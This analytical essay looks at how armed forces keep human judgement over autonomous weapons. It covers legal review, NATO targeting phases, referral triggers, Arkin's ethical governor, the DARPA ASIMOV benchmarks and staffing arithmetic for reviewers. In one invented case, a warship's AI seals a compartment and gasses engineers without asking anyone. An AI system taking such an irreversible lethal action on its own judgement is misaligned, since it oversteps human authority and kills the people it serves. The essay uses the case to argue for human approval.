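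Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers usually carry out the review, using test results and a description of how the armed forces mean to use the weapon. They may find that the drone is unlawful everywhere, for instance because nobody could direct it at a specific military objective. They may also find that it is lawful over open desert but not in a town, or lawful in a town only if a person approves each attack. But they do this before anyone has planned the attack, so they cannot judge whether the harm to the passengers on the bus would be excessive. Each state also applies its own criteria and may change them, so a drone that fails a review this year could pass next year without any improvement.

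Political leaders and senior commanders set the rules of engagement for an operation. They know the enemy, the region and the politics of the war, so this is a good stage for reserved decisions that reflect policy, such as requiring a person to approve any attack within 500 metres of a village. It also suits moral questions that recur in the same form, such as whether to attack troops in retreat. Rules of engagement can also require changes to a weapon's design. An early version of the British missile Brimstone always found its own targets after launch, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for urgent modifications so that a person could select the target with a laser.

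### NATO's targeting cycle

NATO's targeting doctrine sets out a six-phase cycle that connects political aims to individual attacks. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) describes the cycle from the 2008 edition of the doctrine. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) uses the 2015 edition and interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. Before the cycle starts, the North Atlantic Council, where member governments decide together, sets the operation's goals and approves broad sets of targets, such as military supplies. A commander who wants to attack something outside those sets has to ask the council.

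Suppose the enemy is bringing up fuel for an assault. The six phases might then run as follows, although in practice they overlap and staff often go back a step.

1. **Goals.** The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, turns the council's aims into military tasks, such as cutting off the fuel. Knowing the aims but no individual targets, the staff can already rule out destroying anything in the target sets that is civilian.
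2. **Target development.** Intelligence staff work out how the fuel moves and check that their information is still right. They and the legal advisers ask whether each possible target is lawful and politically sensitive, and what an attack might do to civilians. The commander then approves a list in order of priority. This is the stage at which to choose between a depot in a town and trucks on a road.
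3. **Capabilities analysis.** Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the civilian harm. They might reject the drone because it cannot tell fuel tankers from milk tankers, or recommend a smaller warhead.
4. **Assignment.** The joint force commander decides which unit will attack and with what, and passes on any restrictions. A commander who doubts that the unit can comply with the law and its orders can make them stricter.
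5. **Planning and execution.** The unit repeats the earlier steps in more detail. It finds out when civilians use the road and how far fragments of the warhead will fly. Its commander approves the mission, and the crew launches the drone.
6. **Assessment.** Analysts establish what the drone hit, whether this had the intended effect and whether it harmed civilians. It is too late to save anyone in that attack, but commanders can suspend the drone or tighten its limits before the next one.

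People make many of the judgements in this cycle long before anyone launches a weapon. Studying an enemy's supply system can take months, and an intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Software can also affect the target list at this stage, for example by labelling a line of vehicles in surveillance video as a military convoy.

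The cycle works best for targets that staff have studied individually, such as a particular depot. The doctrine calls attacking these targets *deliberate targeting*. But the commander has approved the trucks on the road only as a type, and nobody has studied the one the drone will find. Attacking a target like this is *dynamic targeting*, which goes through the same steps in much less time. As Roorda explains, staff still have to collect more information about the target once it appears, and someone with the authority has to approve the attack. A drone that picks its own truck and fires skips that approval, unless the approval given at launch can cover trucks nobody has seen.

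### The point of no return

Roorda argues that every attack has a moment after which people can no longer influence its direct violent effects, and that the person who lets the attack pass that moment makes the central decision. For a sniper, the moment comes when they pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that can receive new instructions in flight, it comes when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a weapon that searches an area for tanks by itself, it comes at launch, however long the weapon then takes to find one.

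The person who makes this decision has to predict whether the effects will be lawful and consistent with orders. According to Roorda, that depends on knowing five things:

- the situation at the time;
- how the weapon will behave;
- what might change before it strikes;
- how accurate the intelligence is;
- what the law and the orders require.

A weapon does not have to be able to judge proportionality, because a person has to judge whether the weapon suits the place and time of the attack. If that person is not convinced that it does, they should postpone the attack and plan further, or cancel it.

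A radio link therefore moves the central decision from the unit commander at launch, before anyone knows about the bus, to the operator when the drone is about to fire. The operator can then see whether the truck still matches its description, whether somebody is surrendering and whether the bus has arrived. But the operator also needs to know how much the fuel matters to the commander's plan.

### Do early decisions stay valid?

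Ekelhof concludes that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, and that looking only at the moment a weapon fires misses much of that control. Roorda makes a similar argument and adds that anyone who thinks a human is out of the loop is defining the loop too narrowly. Both are right that people make important decisions about an attack even when nobody approves the final shot. For example, a commander who removes the depot in the town from the target list may save more civilians than any operator could by watching a screen.

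But a decision that someone can be shown to have made may no longer be correct when the drone fires. In Ekelhof's example from wars against insurgents, fighters use a hospital as a command centre, so it becomes a military objective. A week later they have moved out and local people have begun to move back in. If the target list still shows a command centre, people may carry out every later phase carefully but on a false assumption. Long chains of decisions have this weakness even when everyone in them is competent, because each stage inherits any earlier mistake that it does not catch.

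Boulanin and colleagues conclude from this that involving people earlier cannot replace controls when the weapon is in use. They want design and review requirements to be based on what the user will need in a specific attack. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, derives a similar requirement from the legal duties of those who plan or decide upon an attack. To meet those duties, they need enough information about the attack and enough power to affect the weapon as circumstances change. McFarland concedes that the law often permits weapons nobody can adjust after launch, such as some missiles and mines, and so treats the requirement as a way to manage risk. The case for having someone who can respond grows with the chance that a change in circumstances will make the attack unlawful.

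The remaining disagreement is smaller than the slogans suggest. Roorda says the central decision must account for possible changes, and recommends limiting operations that lead to dynamic targeting. Ekelhof writes mainly about deliberate targeting. Neither shows that a launch decision involving a busy road would still be right two hours later.

### Limits that preserve an early judgement

A commander can keep an early decision valid for longer by limiting how much can change after it is made. Boulanin and colleagues describe limits on the weapon, including the type of target, the area and the time, and limits on the setting in which it operates.

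Deciding early works best for targets that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles. It works less well for a bridge, which may stop being a military objective as soon as the army no longer needs it, and it works poorly for trucks, because farmers drive them too.

A drone that searches one kilometre of road will encounter fewer unexpected situations than one that searches ten, and the staff can study the shorter stretch much more thoroughly. They can also add places where civilians are likely to be to the no-strike list. Fixing the weapon in one place restricts its area further.

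**Duration.** Suppose buses pass at random, one an hour on average. With the same drone software, the chance that at least one appears is about 86 per cent over two hours but only about 15 per cent over ten minutes. If the unit sends the drone only after surveillance has found a truck, it may need just ten minutes.

At sea, a navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn civilian ships to stay out. On land, troops can put up barriers and warning signs, as they do around anti-vehicle mines. Keeping civilians out is much harder where people live. Few commanders could close ten kilometres of farm road behind enemy lines, and the villagers would have no reason to obey them.

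Limiting the harm one wrong decision can do also helps. A drone with one small missile can make only one wrong strike before it returns, while a drone with eight can repeat the same mistake along the whole road.

These limits make it easier to judge proportionality correctly in advance, but they do not remove the duty to make that judgement and take precautions. Boulanin and colleagues think most situations will need limits on the weapon, control of the setting and live supervision together, with more of one where another is weak. They would relax supervision only in narrow cases, such as attacks on equipment where the other two measures reliably protect civilians. An enemy who jams the link can leave a force dependent on the other limits, so planners should choose those limits with that possibility in mind.

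Roorda points out the paradox that a commander may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one because it is harder to predict. A simple drone that recognises one shape of rocket launcher may miss many launchers, but its operator can learn what causes its mistakes.

### A strict default with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini have expanded their "if-then" rules into a scheme for deciding how late in the process a person must stay involved. They start from three roles that a human must fill for any weapon. As a *fail-safe actor*, the person catches errors that would otherwise harm civilians. Machines make different mistakes from people, so a human may notice at once that the software has misidentified a school bus. As an *accountability attractor*, the person is someone a court can hold responsible if the attack is a crime. As a *moral agency enactor*, the person makes sure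 that decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property come from a moral agent, which a machine is not.

They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, but a supervisor can override it.
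5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

The human is in the loop at levels 1 to 3, on the loop at level 4 and out of the loop at level 5. Boulanin and colleagues, who use a similar scale, warn that a system is really an autonomous weapon if the person rubber-stamps the machine's choice.

Every weapon would have to meet level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed internationally on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest several. Level 4 might be enough for systems that only defend against objects such as incoming shells. Level 3 might be enough for a planned attack on a known target, where the person only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Level 3 might also be enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or some deserts. Weapons that loiter, learn or operate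 in swarms are harder to predict and should normally stay at levels 1 and 2.

They generally consider level 5 unacceptable unless time and space are so limited that each choice of target can be reliably traced to a person. They treat a salvo of missiles fired at one particular line of tanks as level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a person chose that line. They would not make an exception for a missile that searches a mapped area for any target it can find.

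On the farm road, a person would have to choose each truck, because the drone loiters, the trucks have drivers and civilians are nearby. Over an empty desert, the same drone could propose a truck as a target and wait for a person's approval. Before the attack on the depot, someone would need to confirm that the town's residents had not started sheltering in it.

The strict default is the best part of the scheme. It makes whoever invents a new kind of weapon justify giving people less control over it, whereas under a list of prohibitions others would first have to notice the danger. The scheme's weakness is that it requires international agreement. States that could not accept the word "negotiate" in November 2026 are unlikely to agree soon on which missile defences may operate at level 4, and few navies would switch theirs to level 2 while they wait. A defence ministry could adopt the default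 alone and write its own exceptions, but it could then make them too permissive.

Wood would object to the default, since he thinks a person can fully control a weapon by setting its limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini can reply that this depends on how well the person can predict what will happen, and that surprises are common in war. Their argument is stronger than his in the case of a road with an hourly bus.

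### Advance control directives

Devitt's advance control directive records an early decision in enough detail for someone to answer for it. It would describe the drone's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, and the missions it may carry out. It would also cover the relevant law, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, safety procedures, and what to do with a damaged drone. The directive would state which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does, and require the drone to keep records for later review.

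The people writing the directive would prepare it in simulation, where they can slow down fast events and speed up slow ones. A commander could watch a twenty-second attack over ten minutes and ask what should happen if a bus appears in the twelfth second. They would also have to decide what the drone should do when it is not attacking. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel that passes a stranded boat should help, even if this reveals its position. The commander who signs the directive needs to know the weapon in detail. More senior commanders need to understand its main decision points and limits, and probably need to accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

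The idea comes from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to refuse treatments they may later be unable to discuss. Devitt admits that although these directives have been of some use, for example to patients with dementia, much evidence suggests that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody discussed. Devitt replies that a machine is easier to restrict than an illness. That may be true of a robot that looks for trapped miners in a tunnel, but an enemy, unlike an illness, will study the directive and look for gaps in it.

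A force could use both the directive and Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, because they serve different purposes. The scheme's levels establish whether a person must look at the truck before the drone fires. If nobody has to, the directive shows what somebody considered beforehand. Devitt claims only that a justified use of autonomous weapons ought to have such a directive, not that any particular use is justified.

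### Placing the drone's decisions

A sensible rule is to make each decision at the earliest stage when someone knows enough to make it, and to repeat it later if the facts may have changed. The table applies this rule to the drone on the road.

| Stage | Decision about the drone | Who decides | What they do not yet know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | It can hold fire and send pictures to a person | Procurement officials and engineers | Where commanders will use it |
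| Legal review | It may operate near homes only if a person approves each attack | Ministry, on lawyers' advice | Which targets it will attack |
| Rules of engagement | A person approves any attack likely to kill someone | Political leaders and senior commanders | How much a given truck matters |
| Targeting, phases 1 and 2 | Attack fuel trucks, not the depot in the town | Joint force commander | Which trucks will be on the road |
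| Targeting, phases 3 and 4 | Use this drone, with a small warhead | Joint force commander | Who will be near the truck |
| Phase 5, planning | Search one kilometre for ten minutes | Unit commander | Whether the bus will be late |
| Phase 5, launch | The road still looks as it did in the plan | Unit commander or crew | What will arrive after launch |
| Phase 5, final engagement | This truck is military; wait for the bus to pass; call the commander about the sleeping crew | Operator, or the commander if the operator refers the case | The wider plan, unless someone has explained it |
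| Phase 6, assessment | Tighten the limits or suspend the drone | Joint force commander | Whether the next road will be similar |

The bus and the sleeping crew appear near the bottom because nobody could have judged them earlier. If the drone will have no link at that stage, the planners cannot move these decisions to the launch. They have to choose a road and a time at which such decisions are unlikely to arise, or use a different weapon.

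### Who answers for an early decision

Choosing the stage also helps determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. The state is responsible for its armed forces' violations at every stage, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes it liable to pay compensation where appropriate. A person's responsibility depends on what they decided and knew. NATO's doctrine, which Roorda quotes, does not require perfection or allow judgement by hindsight, but it does not excuse "recklessness, negligence and willful blindness".

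An operator who can see the bus and approves the attack is the obvious person to question. Without a link, the person to question is the unit commander, who in effect approved an attack on anything that matched the description. The commander has a reasonable defence if the staff had checked the traffic and kept the search to ten minutes, but a much weaker one if the file contained a bus timetable and the commander still ordered a two-hour search. Devitt adds that a commander whose staff supplied misleading information did not make a fully informed decision, just as a misinformed patient has not truly consented. In that case, part of the responsibility belongs to whoever left out the timetable.

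It is harder to hold the joint force commander liable for assigning the drone days earlier. *Command responsibility* makes superiors liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Under Article 86(2) of the protocol, it applies if the superior knew of the crime, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. The drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The joint force commander can therefore be liable under this doctrine only if a human subordinate committed a crime, such as a unit commander who launched the drone knowing that it would hit civilians. If everyone below the joint force commander acted in good faith, there may be no such crime.

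Prosecutors could instead charge the joint force commander with a crime of their own, but war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A commander who sent the drone to a crowded road knowing that it could not tell tankers from buses might meet that test, but one who misread a technical report probably would not. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that everyone in the chain may have a plausible defence. The programmer could say that they did not choose the road, the reviewer that they did not foresee the mission, and the commander that they did not understand the software. Ekelhof thinks that new technology could shift responsibility towards senior commanders and developers, or leave nobody accountable, if armed forces introduce it without first working out its effects.

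A signed directive would narrow this gap by showing what the commander knew and accepted, although it cannot create criminal intent where there was none. Armed forces can also discipline or dismiss an officer for careless planning that falls short of a crime. The assessment after each attack also changes what people know. A joint force commander who has read the report on the first bus and sends the drone out again with the same limits will find it much harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a strike on a second bus.

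## Writing a trigger that a system can act on

Commanders can reserve the decision about the bus for the operator and the decision about the sleeping crew for themselves, but neither order has any effect unless the drone stops in time. Because the drone has no concept of excessive harm or mercy, someone has to write the trigger in terms of its pictures, map, clock and the output of its recognition software.

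A system can refer a case only on the basis of what it detects, and its data may not include the fact that makes the case difficult, such as what a closed lorry is carrying. The writer of a trigger therefore has to choose a detectable sign that often accompanies a legal or moral question, such as a person near the target, and leave the question to whoever receives the referral. Most of the effort of writing a trigger goes into choosing the sign, because any sign will miss some difficult cases.

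### Confidence, context, novelty and category

The simplest condition to program is a confidence threshold, such as the drone's 90 per cent rule. It is useful when the doubt is about what an object is, and a commander can raise or lower it for each mission. But the same software can be much less reliable in a new place. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of army trucks and mistakes 10 per cent of farm trucks for army ones. Near the front, where half the trucks belong to the army, nine in ten of the trucks it labels as military are labelled correctly. In a farming district where only one truck in ten belongs to the army, half of those labels are wrong. If a commander moves the drone from the front to the farming district without changing anything, it will destroy many farm trucks.

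A confidence threshold also misses every case in which the software identifies the object correctly but the decision is hard for another reason, as with the armed medic.

Context triggers depend on the surroundings. The drone might refer any attack within 500 metres of a school. Like the village rule, this works in dust and darkness, and when the software has misidentified the truck. The rule relies on a map, so it misses whatever the map leaves out, such as a class that now meets in a barn because shelling destroyed the school. The drone can also use its camera to look for people near the target. That would protect the children while they are playing outside the barn, but not during lessons, when the camera can't see them.

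A novelty trigger refers a case to a human when the software encounters something unlike its training examples, using a technique engineers call *out-of-distribution detection*. This helps because a recognition program may otherwise assign an unfamiliar object to a category it already has, labelling a combine harvester as a tank, for example. But the trigger may also refer cases that raise no moral question, such as a truck with snow on its roof when the software learned from summer pictures. And it may miss cases that need human judgement because they resemble the training data, such as a crew asleep beside their truck or an old army truck that now belongs to a farmer.

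Category triggers refer every attack that would affect a certain kind of person or object to a human, however confident the software is. "Any person" is the broadest category and comes closest to General Murray's rule. It covers the medic, the sleeping crew and the soldier in his bath without the drone having to detect what distinguishes them from other people. It fails when the drone does not recognise that something is a person, or cannot see the passengers in a closed van. It also produces the most referrals, and reviewers who approve nearly all of them may stop looking closely.

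A force can use all four triggers and refer any case that meets at least one of them to a person. If all four depend on one camera, this adds less protection than it seems to, because dust that hides a child from the camera prevents both the category trigger and the context trigger from detecting her. At least one trigger should rely on something else, such as the map or the time since a person last looked at the road.

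The wording also determines what the drone does when information is missing. The rule "refer if there is a civilian within 100 metres" lets the drone fire when smoke covers half that area, because it has detected nobody. The rule "refer unless the whole area within 100 metres is visible and empty" makes it wait. The second wording interrupts the operator more often, but it is safer because the drone can stop without recognising the danger.

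A usable trigger must also specify what the system does and whom it alerts. For example, the drone might have to hold fire and send the operator the last minute of video if it cannot see the whole area within 100 metres of the target, or if that area is not empty. This rule would apply until the missile can no longer turn away. Engineers can test a rule like this, but not an instruction to refer morally difficult cases.

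### The naval study's 565 questions

In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) tried to turn legal and ethical worries about autonomy into conditions that engineers and commanders can check. They worked at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US government-funded research centre, and the Office of Naval Research co-sponsored the study.

The team read almost 200 documents, including targeting doctrine, national AI strategies, campaigners' arguments for a ban, and papers on facial recognition, which they regarded as another kind of targeting. They extracted 4,641 concerns, then removed duplicates and any concern that autonomy did not create, that was neither legal nor ethical, or that nobody could measure, test or act on. They worded the remaining 565 as questions, sorted them into 13 groups, which are the "dimensions" of the title, and asked defence specialists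 to comment. They did not rank the questions, because importance depends on the operation and the number of mentions is a poor guide to it. For example, whether a system can recognise surrender came up in only two of the documents.

Several of the questions correspond to the four kinds of trigger:

- Can the operator set a minimum confidence level below which the system may not act without approval?
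- Can the system detect people near or inside a target, even if it cannot categorise them?
- Can it detect that an object is outside its training set?
- Can commanders load rules that list situations in which it must obtain human guidance before going further?

Stumborg and colleagues proposed two main uses for the list. Officials buying a weapon would pick the relevant questions, rewrite them as contract requirements, and divide these into essential and desirable ones. For example, "Can the system recognise a red cross?" becomes "the system shall recognise a red cross", and a supplier that fails to deliver this will generally not get paid. Before an operation, the commander's lawyer would use the questions as a checklist, and the commander would reduce or knowingly accept each remaining risk.

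A supplier can do much more with this than with "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the red cross requirement still lacks much of what a trigger needs. It sets no distance, weather or error rate for recognising the emblem, and it doesn't require the system to hold fire or alert anyone once it has. The division into essential and desirable requirements also depends partly on the budget. A manager short of money could class detecting bystanders as desirable, which would leave the commander with the risk.

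The questions closest to the principle are the hardest to put in a contract. One is whether the system can tell decisions based on rules from decisions based on values or judgement, and query the operator about the latter. General O'Shaughnessy described such a system to the Senate. To test for this ability, an examiner would need many cases that people had already sorted into the two groups, and people disagree about the sorting. The team's method may also have removed some important questions, because concerns that nobody can measure or test are often the ones that most need human judgement.

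Another question is whether the system can detect that an operator is too stressed to decide soundly, and then make decisions that would normally need human oversight. A "yes" here would not be reassuring, because a force that bought this feature would lose its referrals to human judgement when operators were under the most stress. Stumborg and colleagues offer the questions as things to consider rather than requirements, and the study represents their centre's opinion, not Pentagon policy.

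### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had already tried to build legal conditions into a weapon's software. He proposed the project to the US Army's research office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. His team built the *ethical governor*, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out, and it works in four steps.

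1. It converts sensor data and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It compares these with a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the orders oblige the drone to attack this kind of target. If they do not, the drone holds fire.
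4. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected civilian harm within a limit. The limit depends on the target's military importance, on a scale of one to five.

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because it counted the cemetery as cultural property. The funeral did not affect the decision, so that prohibition would not have applied if the same soldiers had been burying a friend in an open field.

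In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The convoy's importance was two out of five, which allowed a low level of civilian harm. The program moved the aim point of a 500-pound bomb until neither building would suffer damage, then approved a release that might kill the people in the taxi. It tried the most effective weapon first and would have considered a smaller one only if it had found no acceptable release point. It therefore never checked whether one of the drone's missiles could have spared the taxi, though with a lower chance of destroying the convoy. An officer might have chosen the missile, or waited for the taxi to leave.

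The taxi case most needed human judgement, but the governor did not refer it to a person. People had authorised the use of force before the mission. During the mission, the design notified the operator when the program blocked an attack, but required no further approval for an attack that passed every check. This is backwards for a trigger, because it is the approved attack that can kill a taxi driver.

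Arkin handled overrides better. An operator could stop any attack at once, but two people had to sign to overrule the system's refusal to attack, and the system would notify military lawyers so they could review the decision afterwards. A force could copy this rule today. It makes restraint easy and requires someone to explain why a refusal was overruled.

The design also assumed that the drone could identify targets accurately and report how certain each identification was, which left the hardest part of the problem to other engineers. The Pentagon does not appear to have adopted the design. Arkin told the magazine that researchers hand in such projects and get "little or no feedback".

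*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) builds on this approach, proposing that rules of engagement be written as clauses that software checks before a system acts. For some classes of attack, several officers would each have a separately administered lock, and the attack could go ahead only if every lock allowed it. This resembles Arkin's two signatures, but the locks are also software, so an attack might pass all of them without any officer having looked at it. The proposal leaves lethal weapons to a later paper, and its military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone.

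### ASIMOV and the attempt to measure ethics

Later American work has concentrated on testing autonomous weapons rather than building ethical judgement into them. In December 2024, DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV. The contractors are developing benchmarks to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a system is to operate in it. They are not building weapons or the algorithms for them. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* compares the intended result to the Technology Readiness Levels that engineers use to rate how mature a technology is, and gives the programme's length as 24 months. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

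DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work. Adherence is easier to measure than morality, but a drone that destroyed the truck and its sleeping crew would follow that intent exactly.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative result so far. DARPA funded the work, and some of the team work at Kitware, one of the seven ASIMOV contractors, although the paper does not mention ASIMOV. *REBAR* breaks five broad principles, such as reliability, down into 135 things that a computer can observe in a simulation. A simulated drone then searched for military targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 settings that varied in how many civilians were present and how close they were.

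The drone classified civilians and enemies well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had civilians near them, even in the easier settings, and Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. So detection alone does not make a trigger. The software had the information a context trigger would need, but the drone did not reliably use it to hold back. It would still have met a contract that required only recognizing civilians.

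The benchmark's scores need careful reading, because an official who looked only at them could prefer a drone that failed a test to one that passed every test. Each test run has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which becomes the drone's score if it passes. The score for a group of tests is the lowest score among those the drone passed, and the confidence figure is the share it passed. In the paper's example, a drone that passes tests of difficulty 30 and 80 scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. If it passes only the harder test, it scores 80 with 50 per cent confidence.

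"Ethical difficulty" also partly means how hard it is to see. In the vehicle-spotting example, difficulty depends on rain, fog, altitude and the position of the sun. On that scale, a medic kneeling over a patient at noon in clear weather is an easy case. Users can define other factors, but they have to think of them first, and planners face the same problem when they write a list of triggers.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) describes a commander who uses simulation to explore far more options than any person could assess. People would choose the ethical measures beforehand, the computer would weigh them against each other during the simulation, and people would then select among the final options. Applying any principle that nobody can turn into a number would be a reserved decision, left to the commander. Akay,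 Tolley and Abbass work at the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, and the US Department of Defense partly funded their paper.

The choice of weights can reverse how a computer ranks two scenarios for using a weapon. In the paper's invented example, the weapon scores 15 for protecting friendly troops and 4 for proportionality in the first scenario, and 8 and 10 in the second. One method calculates the weights from the simulation data and gives troop protection 54 per cent and proportionality 46 per cent. The first scenario then ranks higher, with a total of 9.94 against 8.92. Another method also takes account of an expert's expectations and gives proportionality 93 per cent. The second scenario then ranks higher, with 9.86 against 4.77.

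Akay and colleagues give more weight to measures that vary between situations, because these help to tell the options apart. They accept that casualties should therefore count for less if they are high in every scenario. This makes sense for sorting options, but it is morally odd, and a person might look at the same results and reject every option. A trigger can cover this case by referring the decision to a person whenever any single measure passes a fixed limit, whatever the weighted total. Such a limit would matter even more if an autonomous weapon used the same method to decide whether to fire, as the team suggests it could.

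Another approach is to train the commander. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes a program being tested in an ethics course at West Point. Cadets choose which tasks to delegate to autonomous weapons in a given scenario, and the program scores their choices and gives feedback. Commanders who have practised this may write better triggers, but ethics scores depend on their designers' views as much as weapon settings do.

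### Adjusting autonomy and certifying it

A trigger can reduce a system's freedom for one task or one stretch of road and restore it afterwards, without stopping the whole system. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues interviewed 20 people from the UK Ministry of Defence and industry for the Royal Navy-funded study *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* Most of the interviewees confused automated equipment with autonomous systems, but they agreed that autonomy should be adjustable, "analogous to a volume control". Some developers of ships and cars had learned this after they left out manual controls and had to refit the vehicles or abandon the trials.

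Spayne and colleagues give an example of why the setting matters. Fire breaks out in a warship's machinery space, and the ship's AI calculates that the engineers inside can't put out the fire or escape before it reaches a leaking fuel valve. The AI seals the compartment and floods it with gas, which kills the engineers and saves the ship. A chief engineer might have done the same, or might have given them another minute. With adjustable autonomy, the crew could leave the alarms and pumps on automatic but require a person's approval before the system releases gas into any compartment with someone in it. This is a category trigger, and it works if the system can detect where the crew are.

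The system or its operator still has to reduce the level of autonomy when a situation becomes morally difficult. The system would have to detect such situations, which is the original problem, and an operator would have to be watching. Changing the level at a line on the map avoids both problems. The drone might search freely over the desert but need approval for every attack once it crosses into farmland.

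The force also needs evidence that the trigger works, and the British system for providing it has a gap. Equipment authorities certify that a machine is safe to operate, and training authorities ensure that people operate it safely. Neither role covers software that has learned its behaviour from data. Equipment inspectors cannot assess such software by their usual methods, and training authorities, whose expertise is in training sailors, do not know how to check a training dataset. Spayne and colleagues found this gap by reviewing the literature, before their interviews. They propose a further category of certificate for a system that is "safe to operate itself safely".

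Under their scheme, the navy would first ask whether the task needs autonomy at all. A system that passed would receive interim approval, and full approval would follow only after a long record of safe use. The navy could withdraw either. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a similar series of gates for AI in combat systems. Before full deployment, a system would have to meet a minimum standard for alignment, justified confidence, governance, data and the readiness of its human users.

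A record of safe use is weak evidence that a trigger works, because the cases that should set it off may be rare. A drone could fly for months without meeting a bus behind a truck. Testers therefore have to stage many such cases. Even 100 staged cases without a missed referral would not rule out a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Spayne and colleagues expected that some systems would never qualify and judged that buying autonomous systems as the rule was not yet viable.

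### A worked example

This invented example shows how a threshold affects both the number of mistakes and the number of staff a force needs. A system watching a road detects 200 vehicles in an hour, 40 military and 160 civilian. It clears a vehicle for attack if its confidence that the vehicle is military is high, ignores the vehicle if that confidence is low, and refers anything in between to a person.

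The system clears 32 vehicles for attack, 2 of which are civilian. It refers 46, of which 38 are civilian, and ignores the other 122, which include 2 military vehicles. Each referral takes 3 minutes, so an hour's referrals take 138 minutes and the force needs three reviewers. If the reviewers wrongly approve an attack on 5 per cent of the civilian vehicles they see, they add an average of 1.9 mistaken attacks to the system's 2, making 3.9 in all.

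If the commander raises the threshold for clearing a vehicle, the system clears only 20 military vehicles and an average of 0.4 civilian ones an hour. The rest go to the reviewers, increasing their load to 57.6 referrals an hour. The table also shows what happens if the commander requires a person to approve every attack.

| Per hour, on average | Original threshold | Stricter threshold | A person approves every attack |
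|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles cleared by the system | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Civilian vehicles cleared by the system | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Military vehicles referred | 8 | 18 | 38 |
| Civilian vehicles referred | 38 | 39.6 | 40 |
| Minutes of review | 138 | 172.8 | 234 |
| Reviewers needed | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Civilian vehicles wrongly approved by reviewers | 1.9 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Total mistaken attacks | 3.9 | about 2.4 | 2 |

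The stricter threshold prevents about 1.5 mistaken attacks an hour without adding staff. The system used to make just over half of the mistakes, but the reviewers now make more than four in five. Raising the threshold further can prevent at most another 0.4 an hour, so a commander who wants fewer mistakes has to improve the reviewing.

The three reviewers have little spare time, however, with 172.8 minutes of work to fit into a combined 180 minutes, and vehicles on a road tend to arrive in groups. If the reviewers hurry and their error rate rises from 5 to about 9 per cent, the benefit of the stricter threshold disappears. A force has to measure the real error rate, and 5 per cent may be an underestimate for the vehicles that the stricter threshold adds, because these are the civilian vehicles that look most like military ones.

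A second opinion could help more than a higher threshold. Suppose the force keeps the stricter threshold and has another reviewer check only the attacks that the first reviewer approved. This adds about 20 reviews an hour, bringing the total review time to 233 minutes per hour. The force would need four reviewers, the same number as if a person approved every attack once. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, mistaken attacks would fall to about 0.5 an hour. Both reviewers would be watching the same blurred video, however, so their mistakes would not be fully independent and the real figure would lie between 0.5 and 2.4.

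These totals count only civilian vehicles that a person or the system mistook for military ones. Under the stricter threshold, the system still correctly identifies and clears 20 military vehicles an hour without human review, and any of them could have a bus behind it or a crew asleep in the back. A commander who wants a person to consider those cases also needs a context or category trigger, and more reviewers to respond to it.

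## Checking that the person can exercise judgement

The worked example assumed that reviewers wrongly approve attacks on 5 per cent of the civilian vehicles they see. A force has to measure its real rate, because a trigger only refers the decision to a person and does not ensure that the person can judge it well. An operator with twelve seconds, a blurred picture and an impatient commander will probably give whatever answer the machine suggested.

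### What judgement needs

Suppose the bus pulls up behind the truck, and the drone holds fire and sends its operator a minute of video. To judge the attack, the operator needs:

- time to watch the video, look at the map and think before the chance to decide has gone;
- information that does not come from the machine, such as a second camera or a call to an intelligence officer;
- training in how the drone works, how it fails, and what the law and the orders require;
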